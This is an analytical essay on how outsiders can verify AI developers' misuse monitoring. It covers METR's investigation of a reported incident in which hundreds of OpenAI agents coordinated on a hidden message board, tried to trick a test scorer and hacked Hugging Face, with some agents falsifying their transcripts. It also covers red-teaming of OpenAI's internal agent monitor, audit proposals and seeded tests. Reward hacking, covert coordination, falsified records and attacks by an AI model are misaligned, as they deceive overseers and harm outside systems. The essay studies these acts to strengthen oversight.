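OpenAI asked for the investigation and chose the dates it would cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The researchers could therefore reconstruct the attack in detail, but their task did not include finding out why nobody at OpenAI noticed it.

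The outside reviewers planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI's offices but spent six days there over three visits. After the first visit, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and after the second, they reported that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back both times.

At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used a particular message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The reviewers also had 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

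Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. They mainly seemed to be looking for information about the test's automatic scorer, to trick it into passing them. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The main participant was an internal model.

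### How far the researchers could trust the records

OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had. They also tested for missing transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but because many transcripts had small gaps, they put the share they could see at a bit over 90%. This is better evidence than OpenAI's word, because withholding transcripts would have left messages on the board that the researchers couldn't trace to any transcript, though both sets of records came from OpenAI.

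Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler cases. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that the researchers could check their method.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The agents ran on Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Their search for falsified entries missed several that the researchers already knew about. A reviewer who uses software to look for what a company's monitoring missed will also miss some things.

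The choice of dates was a bigger limitation for assessing monitoring. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Data from the excluded weeks in May and June could show whether OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings and what they did about them, which is close to what California now alleges.

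OpenAI investigated the failure of its safeguards itself. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit.

### What the same access would show about customers

If OpenAI gave the same three researchers six days with its records of misuse by customers, they could learn a great deal about a known case. With the conversations from both of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's accounts, along with any flags and reviewers' notes, they could probably establish in a day whether OpenAI's tools had flagged the second account and whether anyone had looked at it, which outsiders still cannot determine. But a review on the August terms would have excluded the flags and notes, because they are evidence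 of how well safeguards worked. For monitoring, the questions reviewers are allowed to ask matter at least as much as the number of transcripts they receive.

Cases that nobody knows about would be much harder to find. Nearly all the agents in the July attack used the same message board, so a single search found almost all of them. People who misuse ChatGPT have nothing like that in common, so the researchers would need to search widely through ordinary conversations and depend on OpenAI to run the search.

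The researchers could still adapt the check they used on the transcripts. For example, if police, victims and other companies had reported 20 accounts for serious misuse, and the researchers found that OpenAI's tools had flagged 12 of them before the reports arrived, monitoring would have caught 60% of these cases. With only 20 cases, chance alone means the true rate for cases of this kind could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

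The sample would also be skewed in two directions. Outsiders may mostly notice crude misuse, which is also easier for software to catch, so monitoring would look better than it is. But a user whom OpenAI bans early may never do anything that reaches the police, so the sample would miss those successes.

The cost of screening ordinary conversations would be manageable. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript, but ordinary conversations are far shorter. If screening one cost a cent (an invented figure), the same credit would cover 40 million of them. Users' privacy would be a bigger obstacle.

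The August investigation accidentally produced one small piece of evidence about misuse monitoring. When the researchers used Sol to analyse the attack, OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers initially interfered with their work, and OpenAI had to give them a version without the classifiers. This shows that the classifiers were running, and suggests that they did not reliably distinguish hacking from investigating a hack.

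### A direct test of OpenAI's internal monitoring

Another review that summer more directly addressed whether monitoring works. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe how one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to IT之家's *外部评估人员发现OpenAI内部监控系统漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI had someone accompany them throughout and required them to use its computers, which they could not take off the premises.

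METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The article also reports that METR found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed in its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

"Eligible" is a modest standard, because a monitor can examine a conversation and still miss the misuse in it. For example, if 85% of a service's conversations reach its classifiers, and the classifiers catch 80% of the misuse in those conversations, the service catches 68% of all misuse, provided that misuse is equally common in the other 15%. The true figure is lower if people with bad intentions are more likely to use the unmonitored part of the service. A developer that reports only its classifier's performance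 on a test set leaves out the misuse in conversations the classifier never examines.

Two specialists with three weeks and access to the source code could only narrow the unmonitored share to between 6% and 25%. An AI Office official who asks a developer the same question by letter will probably get either a range or a figure more precise than the evidence supports.

This exercise went further than any document review could, testing whether the monitoring operated and, to a good extent, whether it was effective. It covered OpenAI's own agents but not its customers. METR's other reviews of monitoring this year also left customers out. In March, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at Anthropic, which also found several new weaknesses. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI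 might act against their developers' wishes, and the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. Good results in these reviews would be weak evidence that the companies notice a customer who asks about nerve agents.

### What developers' own misuse reports prove

Most of what the public knows about how developers catch customers misusing their models comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies of misuse, and Google publishes similar reports on attackers who use its Gemini models.

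Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that they involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

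| What Anthropic reports | What an outsider could confirm | What an outsider could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| It disrupted operations in seven areas | Some details, if an operation left public traces or a victim comes forward | How many other operations it found, and how it chose which to describe |
| It banned the accounts in every case | Very little, because only Anthropic can see its list of accounts | Whether the same people came back under other names |
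| It shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate | That it did so, if a recipient says so | Which cases it decided not to share |
| It strengthened its safeguards afterwards | Whether Claude now refuses similar requests | Whether its monitoring now flags accounts like these |
| Fable and Mythos-class models featured in only one case | Nothing | Whether misuse of those models was rare or went unnoticed |

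Readers could easily draw too much comfort from the last row, because a short list of cases is consistent with several explanations. The newer models may have better safeguards, fewer people may have had access to them for long enough to cause trouble, or people who get help from a more capable model may be harder to spot.

Anthropic's report, like OpenAI's June report on influence operations, is good evidence that monitoring is taking place, but it cannot include the cases that monitoring missed. Developers also choose when to publish. Anthropic's previous threat reports came out in March, August and November 2025, and the next one followed ten months later. A neglected review queue could have gone unnoticed for most of that time.

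Anthropic could make its reports more informative, without revealing its detection methods, by stating how many cases began with an outside tip. If 15 of 50 did, readers would know that its own tools had probably missed those 15, or at least had not yet caught them.

### Tests by government institutes

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute try to break through developers' safeguards, usually by agreement with the developer. Developers also hire private testers to do this. The testers write their own dangerous-looking requests, so their work partly resembles a seeded test. But they mostly measure whether someone can get a harmful answer out of the model, whereas a monitoring test would measure whether the company notices the attempt.

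According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the UK institute found one method in testing that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was fixing the problem, and that in practice a user who developed such a method would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost the account. That claim about the flags and the account was OpenAI's prediction rather than a test result.

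That prediction may well be right, and it matters. Suppose it takes 300 attempts to find a request that works. If one company bans accounts after 30 flagged attempts, most people will never get that far. If another company leaves its flags unread, users can keep trying until they succeed or give up. A test that reports only the successful request cannot distinguish these two companies.

To check the prediction, the institute would have to use ordinary accounts and record how many the developer banned, how quickly, and whether a person or software made the decision. Testing by agreement can prevent this, because the developer may exempt testers' accounts from bans so that they can finish their work. The published result for GPT-5 is therefore evidence of how well refusals and automatic filters work, but it doesn't measure the later stages of monitoring, from the flag to the ban.

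### Scores based on public documents

Researchers can also score companies without their cooperation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compared the public disclosures of 16 companies with eight commitments they had made to the US government starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights against theft, averaging 17%.

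The reviewers used only information that the companies had released, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. They acknowledge that a company might keep a commitment without publishing any evidence of it, but defend the method partly as fair, since companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". Relying on published information is reasonable for comparing how open companies are, but it is a serious weakness for checking whether they monitor their models. The criteria closest to monitoring cover whether a company reports areas of inappropriate use and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse. A company can earn credit for describing such a team even if the team is months behind in its work.

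*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One researcher initially scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and another initially scored governance. The researchers wrote more than 100,000 words to justify the scores and suggest improvements.

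OpenAI scored 83% in one study and at most 35% in the other. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things, but the gap shows that a single percentage is a poor guide to whether a company is safe.

The researchers who scored the frameworks judged them as written and warn that practice may differ. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers also note that their method may underrate a careful company that writes little down.

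These scores show at most that monitoring exists on paper. They can still help California enforce SB 53. The Attorney General can use low scores for detail to identify frameworks that contain few promises a court could enforce, and perhaps to decide which companies to ask for a clearer document.

### Who pays, who grants access and who can edit

| Check | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can limit publication | Highest level of proof |
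|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, August 2026 | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, though the researchers could say if it removed something important | Existence of usable logs |
| Rein and Kaufman, October 2026 | The published terms do not settle this | OpenAI | OpenAI | Operation and part of effectiveness, for OpenAI's own agents |
| Developers' misuse reports | The developer | The developer | The developer | Operation, in cases the developer chose |
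| Government safeguard tests | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement | Effectiveness of refusals and filters |
| Scores from public documents | The researchers or their funders | Nobody | Nobody | Existence, on paper |

METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no fee for the August investigation, so it didn't have a paid auditor's most obvious reason to go easy on the developer. But METR still depends on developers for access and would have to be invited back, whereas a company's auditor under Europe's platform law has a legal right to see the records.

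Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This concern affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Their worry is reasonable, since a report that ended all future access would also be bad for safety. But it means the findings that were awkward for OpenAI deserve particular attention, because the researchers had good reason to check those carefully.

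OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Where OpenAI cut something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe the cut. Readers can't see what was removed, but the researchers state on the front page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

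The terms of the monitoring test were stricter. According to IT之家, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report, agreed to publish only a summary, and could not disclose details of what OpenAI removed from it. Rein and Kaufman describe sharing the report with OpenAI's researchers and security staff. OpenAI had some justification for these limits, because a public list of unfixed weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get around it. That reason becomes weaker once the company has fixed the weaknesses, and it does not justify keeping the full version from a regulator. In Europe, the AI Office could probably demand a copy under Article 91 if it needed the report to assess compliance.

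These relationships also matter to the AI Office, because METR gives it technical assistance. If the Commission wanted to appoint METR for an evaluation, it would have to decide whether the free computing and OpenAI's right to cut the report compromised METR's independence. Few other groups have comparable experience of working inside a frontier developer.

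## Proposals for third-party review of monitoring

OpenAI chose most of the terms for METR's reviews, including the dates they covered and how much the public could read. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would set such terms in advance, through a shared standard or by law. Most concern all of a developer's safety practices, so their value for misuse monitoring depends on whether the outside reviewer would see flags, logs and the decisions of the developer's own reviewers.

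### Reviews that developers would commission

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer hire an outside firm to check whether it follows its own framework. A separate "adequacy" review would assess whether the framework is any good. A compliance review could therefore establish that monitoring operates as promised. It would measure how effective the monitoring is only if the developer had promised a result, such as catching 90% of requests for help with weapons. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

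No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. The four largest accountancy firms know how to check compliance and handle confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR know the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a more ambitious developer hire one of the big accountancy firms, with an evaluation group as its subcontractor.

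They sort the evidence into four tiers:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as process documents and internal reports;
- operational, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish;
- technical, such as monitoring dashboards, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the live service.

The cheapest version of the review uses only the structural tier. A reviewer with an organisation chart could confirm little more than that the developer has a head of misuse monitoring. Only the "comprehensive" version includes dashboards and logs.

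The developer also decides what happens after the review. At a minimum, it announces that a review took place and carries on as before. In the comprehensive version, it publishes a summary, gives government bodies and major customers more detail, and delays certain steps, such as releasing a model, until it has fixed the most important failures. Delay gives the developer a strong incentive to fix problems found before a launch. It works less well for monitoring, because postponing the next model doesn't fix the monitoring of the current one, which people are already using while flags accumulate.

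### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of a favourable review can tell how thorough it was. Auditors would examine the whole company and judge it against the law, industry best practice and its own policies. They would cover four kinds of risk, including deliberate misuse by customers.

| Level | Time and access | What it could show about monitoring | Rough cost |
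|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; the model through an API, written statements, a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; decision records, escalation logs, interviews across several teams | Whether practice matches policy in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; any system or decision, with continuous automated checks | Most concealment, and important changes as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
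| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

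Level 1 is too weak for misuse monitoring. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and the paper lists "gaps between documentation and actual practice" among the things an audit at this level cannot detect. A review queue that nobody reads is one such gap. A level 2 auditor could find it, but only by choosing to look at that queue, because auditors at this level assume that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively lying.

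Brundage and colleagues describe two mistakes that an auditor of monitoring could easily make. The first is to examine the best-known product and assume the rest are similar. A developer might monitor its chatbot very well but not monitor the API through which thousands of businesses use the same model. The second is to miss a change made after the audit, such as a new flagging threshold. To deal with such changes, the paper proposes that each certificate state the conditions it depends on and become invalid when they change. A certificate for monitoring might remain valid only while the flagging threshold stays the same and the review team has at least thirty people. This suits monitoring better than a yearly report, but developers adjust their classifiers all the time, and the paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

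At level 4, tamper-evident logs would show whether anyone had altered the records, which would make it much harder for a company to delete awkward flags before an audit. The logs would not help an auditor find a dangerous conversation that nobody had flagged.

### Licensed verification bodies

Fathom, a nonprofit policy group, wants governments to license private "independent verification organisations" that compete to assess AI companies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a voluntary version in which a company that passes gets protection from some liability. This gives developers a reason to take part, but it might make it harder for someone harmed by misuse to sue a developer whose monitoring had failed. The developers with the worst monitoring also have the least reason to volunteer.

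California's SB 813 is the most prominent state proposal. In an earlier draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, ordinary registered auditors would check whether a system met the legal minimum, and a smaller group of verification organisations would judge whether it went well beyond that. Lawmakers later removed the commission that was to write the standards. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the legislature passed the bill on 30 August 2026 and sent it to Governor Newsom. The bill directs the state to set up a framework for designating verification organisations.

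Other states have moved more cautiously. Under a Virginia law of April 2026, a legislative commission is to study the idea, as Fathom (2026) announced. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, Fathom reports. Bills in Minnesota and Ohio would create licences for verification organisations, though Ohio's *House Bill 628* was still in committee.

Developers that choose among competing verifiers may prefer the most lenient, as with Europe's platform audits. Fathom replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". That threat is weak for catastrophic misuse, because catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could approve bad monitoring for ten years before anything exposed it. Regular seeded tests by a second organisation would reveal the verifier's carelessness much sooner.

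To further guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues would create an official body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other fields usually cap the share of a firm's fees from any one client at 10% or 15%. A specialist AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, so Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. At levels 3 and 4, where they want stricter independence, they would have someone other than the developer pay for the audit.

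### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require two kinds of outside review. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

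The first review would be a yearly audit of whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework, much like the clause California dropped. It would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor could see records and systems and talk to staff. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

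The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to continually assess whether their framework, governance, "risk-monitoring" and mitigation were adequate. The bill does not define "risk-monitoring", but the term very probably includes misuse monitoring, because the assessment has to cover risks from customers' use as well as internal use. The bill also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than SB 53 does, since it includes help with developing a cyber weapon even where a person directs the attack.

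The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with this opinion, and publishes the report with redactions.

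Officials receive the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot negotiate over its wording first, as OpenAI could with METR. Officials can also ask for the unredacted version and its supporting material. If the verifier learns between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because the developer has disbanded its review team, the verifier must tell both officials and the developer within seven days.

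The bill, however, defines adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model might therefore pass with poor monitoring, because its benefits in medicine or software would count in its favour. Even if a verifier showed that better classifiers would halve the number of weapons requests that go unnoticed, the developer could reply that the benefits already outweigh the risk.

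The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, a point SB 53 leaves open. A developer that broke a promise of human review for 90 days would therefore risk up to $90 million in penalties. State attorneys general could also sue if they had signed up to receive the reports.

Developers face less pressure to follow a verifier's advice. The penalties for the largest developers cover refusing access, failing to hire a verifier and failing to respond, but not rejecting a recommendation. Commerce could fill this gap with regulations on corrective action. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. A monitoring system that misses a fifth of weapons requests is a serious problem, but it might not count as an imminent risk.

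The rules for revoking licences give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses frankly. If a model that a verifier approved proves inadequate, the verifier would lose its licence unless it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier might respond by listing every possible weakness, which would make the important ones harder to spot. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing their licence would be their main incentive to be careful.

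| | Homewood and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A firm the developer picks | Independent auditors, accredited from level 2 | A competent third party the developer picks | A licensed organisation the developer picks |
| Access | The developer decides | Grows with the level | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems, unredacted |
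| Standard | The developer's framework | Company policies, law and best practice | The developer's framework | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Who sees the result | The developer decides | Full report for the board and sometimes regulators, summary for the public | Redacted report for officials and the public | Full report for federal officials, redacted one for the public |
| After a failure | The developer may delay a release | Recommendations; a certificate can lapse | Penalties for breaking the framework | Corrections, penalties for obstruction, suspension in an emergency |

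### Anthropic's draft and the Senate proposals

Anthropic has circulated a competing bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

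An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. On this description, an evaluator that discovered a serious problem in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven weeks before reporting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours instead start when the verifier reaches its conclusion.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, adds that a federal judge would decide and that the bill would override some state laws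 on disclosure and incident reporting. A backlog of unread flags would almost never meet this threshold by itself.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic’s draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suspects that business interests won out over safety. Anthropic described its proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, it said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

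*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block models. A duty of care could apply to a developer that had promised nothing about monitoring, though a court would then have to decide how much monitoring was reasonable. A separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Disclosure alone would not reveal misuse that a company never noticed. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that rely on the federal government for testing.

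### Reading the promises

None of these texts explains in detail how to review misuse monitoring, but a hypothetical example shows how a reviewer with good access might do it. A developer handles 10 million conversations in a month, and 100 of them are misuse. Its monitoring flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 misuse cases. The true miss rate is 20%, but neither the developer nor the reviewer knows this.

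The reviewer starts with the developer's promises. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each one into "controls", which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. A promise of "human review of serious flags" could become four checks:

- a named person is responsible for the queue every day;
- someone opens each serious flag within 24 hours;
- every change to a threshold has a written reason;
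- a second reviewer rereads a share of the dismissed flags.

If the developer cannot say what a promise means in practice, the reviewer records it as too vague to assess.

Checklists can lead staff to focus on meeting the listed targets rather than reviewing flags carefully. If flags must be closed within 24 hours, staff under pressure may close them just before the deadline without reading them properly. The third-party reviewer therefore also needs to examine staff's decisions on the flags.

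### Following flags to their outcomes

The reviewer next follows a random 200 of the 10,000 flags to the final decision, which is enough to test whether staff work on time. The sample is a poor test of whether staff recognise real misuse, because only 80 of the flags point to any. On average, the sample would contain 1.6 of those 80, and it has about a 20% chance of containing none.

It makes sense to add every case that staff confirmed as serious and the dismissed flags that the classifier scored highest. Suppose the software flagged 80 of 100 real cases, and staff confirmed 70 of those and wrongly dismissed the other 10. The software would have caught 80% of the misuse, but the company would have acted on only 70%. If the classifier's scores are reasonably accurate, rereading the 500 highest-scored dismissals should turn up several of the 10 mistakes.

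The privacy objection to this step is fairly mild, because the developer's staff may already have read these conversations. The developer can also log every file the reviewer opens.

Secure computing may eventually reduce how much testers and companies have to reveal to each other. Brundage and colleagues mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware that shields both sides' material, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

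Leaks of detection methods are a more serious risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They report that in one case an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Developers can vet reviewers and divide the work so that nobody sees the whole system. Reviewers also don't need the classifier's code to check whether someone opened a flag on time.

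### Talking to staff

Interviews can explain what the files show. If the time spent on each flag fell by half in March, an employee who reviews flags may know that a manager set a new quota. Questions about specific events, such as "How many flags were waiting when you came in on Monday?", work better than questions about policy because the outside reviewer can compare the answers with the logs.

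However, employees may not speak openly. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, worries about breaking confidentiality agreements, and loyalty to coworkers who all gain when the company does well. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions from management about what staff may say. The outside reviewer should also choose whom to interview and include contractors, who may do much of the reading.

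### Why a random sample of conversations finds almost nothing

So far the review has covered only flagged conversations. The 20 missed cases are among the other 9,990,000, and the obvious way to look for them is to read a random sample.

A sample of 50,000 conversations would contain about 0.1 missed cases on average, so it would have roughly a 90% chance of containing none. At two minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take one person almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of work. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case, the reviewer would need to sample about 1.4 million conversations.

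A sample with no missed cases would also prove little. Finding none in 50,000 conversations is consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 600 missed cases in the full set. If the monitoring had caught 80 cases and missed 600, its miss rate would be 88%. The developer could still truthfully announce that independent experts had read 50,000 conversations and found no undetected misuse.

The privacy objection is strongest here, since tens of thousands of innocent people would have a stranger read their conversations for almost no benefit.

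Rerunning the classifier at a lower threshold can narrow the search for missed misuse. If it picks out 20,000 of the unflagged conversations and these include 10 of the 20 missed cases, one in 2,000 of the selected conversations would be misuse, compared with one in 500,000 of all the unflagged ones. Reviewing only the selected conversations would still miss the other 10 cases.

### Seeded tests

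Because real misuse is rare, 50 seeded tests would give a reviewer more information about the miss rate than 50,000 random conversations. Suppose testers send 50 imitations of misuse through ordinary paid accounts and the monitoring misses 10. The estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. If seeded and real misuse are equally hard to catch, then besides the 80 real cases it flagged, the developer missed an estimated 20, with a range of about 10 to 39.

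Running four times as many tests only roughly halves the width of the interval. With 40 misses in 200 tests, the estimated miss rate is still 20%, and the interval is about 15% to 26%.

If a monitoring system catches all 300 test cases, its miss rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% miss rate would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all. This holds only if the tests are different enough from one another. If the testers wrote ten scripts and sent each one 30 times with small changes, they would have something closer to ten tests, and catching all ten would only make it unlikely that the miss rate is above about 26%.

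Testers should track what happens to each case after the software flags it. For example, the software might flag 40 of the 50 test accounts, staff might open 36 of those cases, and the developer might act against 30 of the accounts. The software's miss rate would be 20%, but 40% of the simulated misusers would still be free to continue. The developer can also use these figures to decide where to spend its money.

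A convincing imitation of a violent threat might lead the developer to call the police, so someone at the company but outside the monitoring team has to know about the test and be able to stop the call. Brundage and colleagues want legal and contractual protection for good-faith testers, including protection from account suspensions. In a seeded test, though, the tester hopes to see suspensions, so the developer should suspend test accounts as usual and restore them afterwards.

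### Why seeded cases may be easier to catch

Testers can only imitate the misuse they have thought of. They may draw on the same public examples that the developer used to train its classifiers, in which case a good result partly reflects that overlap. A tester on a two-week contract will also rarely match the effort of a real misuser, who has more time and a stronger motive. A misuser may spend months learning which phrases lead to a refusal, spread the work over several accounts, and hide one dangerous question in weeks of ordinary chemistry homework.

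Tests are also limited because they must be harmless. Testers have to stop before they obtain real instructions for a weapon, so they cannot easily imitate the later stages of a dangerous project.

Some differences make seeded cases harder to catch than real ones. A real misuser may pay with a card linked to a banned account or have a history the company already finds suspicious, while a test account is new and has neither. On balance, the tests probably overstate how well monitoring catches skilled misusers, but nobody can tell by how much without more real cases to compare.

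A reviewer can at least report results for each kind of test separately. Suppose 25 of the 50 tests were crude requests and the other 25 were carefully disguised, and the monitoring caught all the crude ones but missed 10 of the disguised ones. The miss rate for disguised misuse is then 40%, with a wide interval of about 23% to 59%. If four-fifths of real misuse is disguised, the real miss rate is closer to 32% than to the 20% found across all 50 tests.

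### Announced tests

Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", when staff improve their habits just before a scheduled review. A developer that expects testers in May could lower its flagging thresholds in April, pay its own reviewers overtime and return to normal in June. The outside reviewer can reduce this risk by choosing flags raised months before the review was announced, since staff can no longer change when they opened them. Seeded tests can also run at unpredictable times during the year.

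Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work in environments where the company cannot watch their tests, and that companies promise not to look at the test material or train on it. These rules, like switching off the logs, suit tests of what a model can do but would defeat a test of monitoring, in which the company must see the conversations without knowing which ones are tests. Once the testers reveal which accounts they used, the company can learn from them, so the next round needs new scripts.

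### Cost and reporting

A review like this one would probably resemble level 2 and cost $1 million or more. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold spends about $330 million a year on AI, so a $1 million review would add about 0.3% to its spending. If each seeded test took half a day to write and follow up, 50 of them would take about 200 hours, far less time than reading the random sample. Cost is a better reason to exempt small companies than to leave seeded tests out of reviews of large ones.

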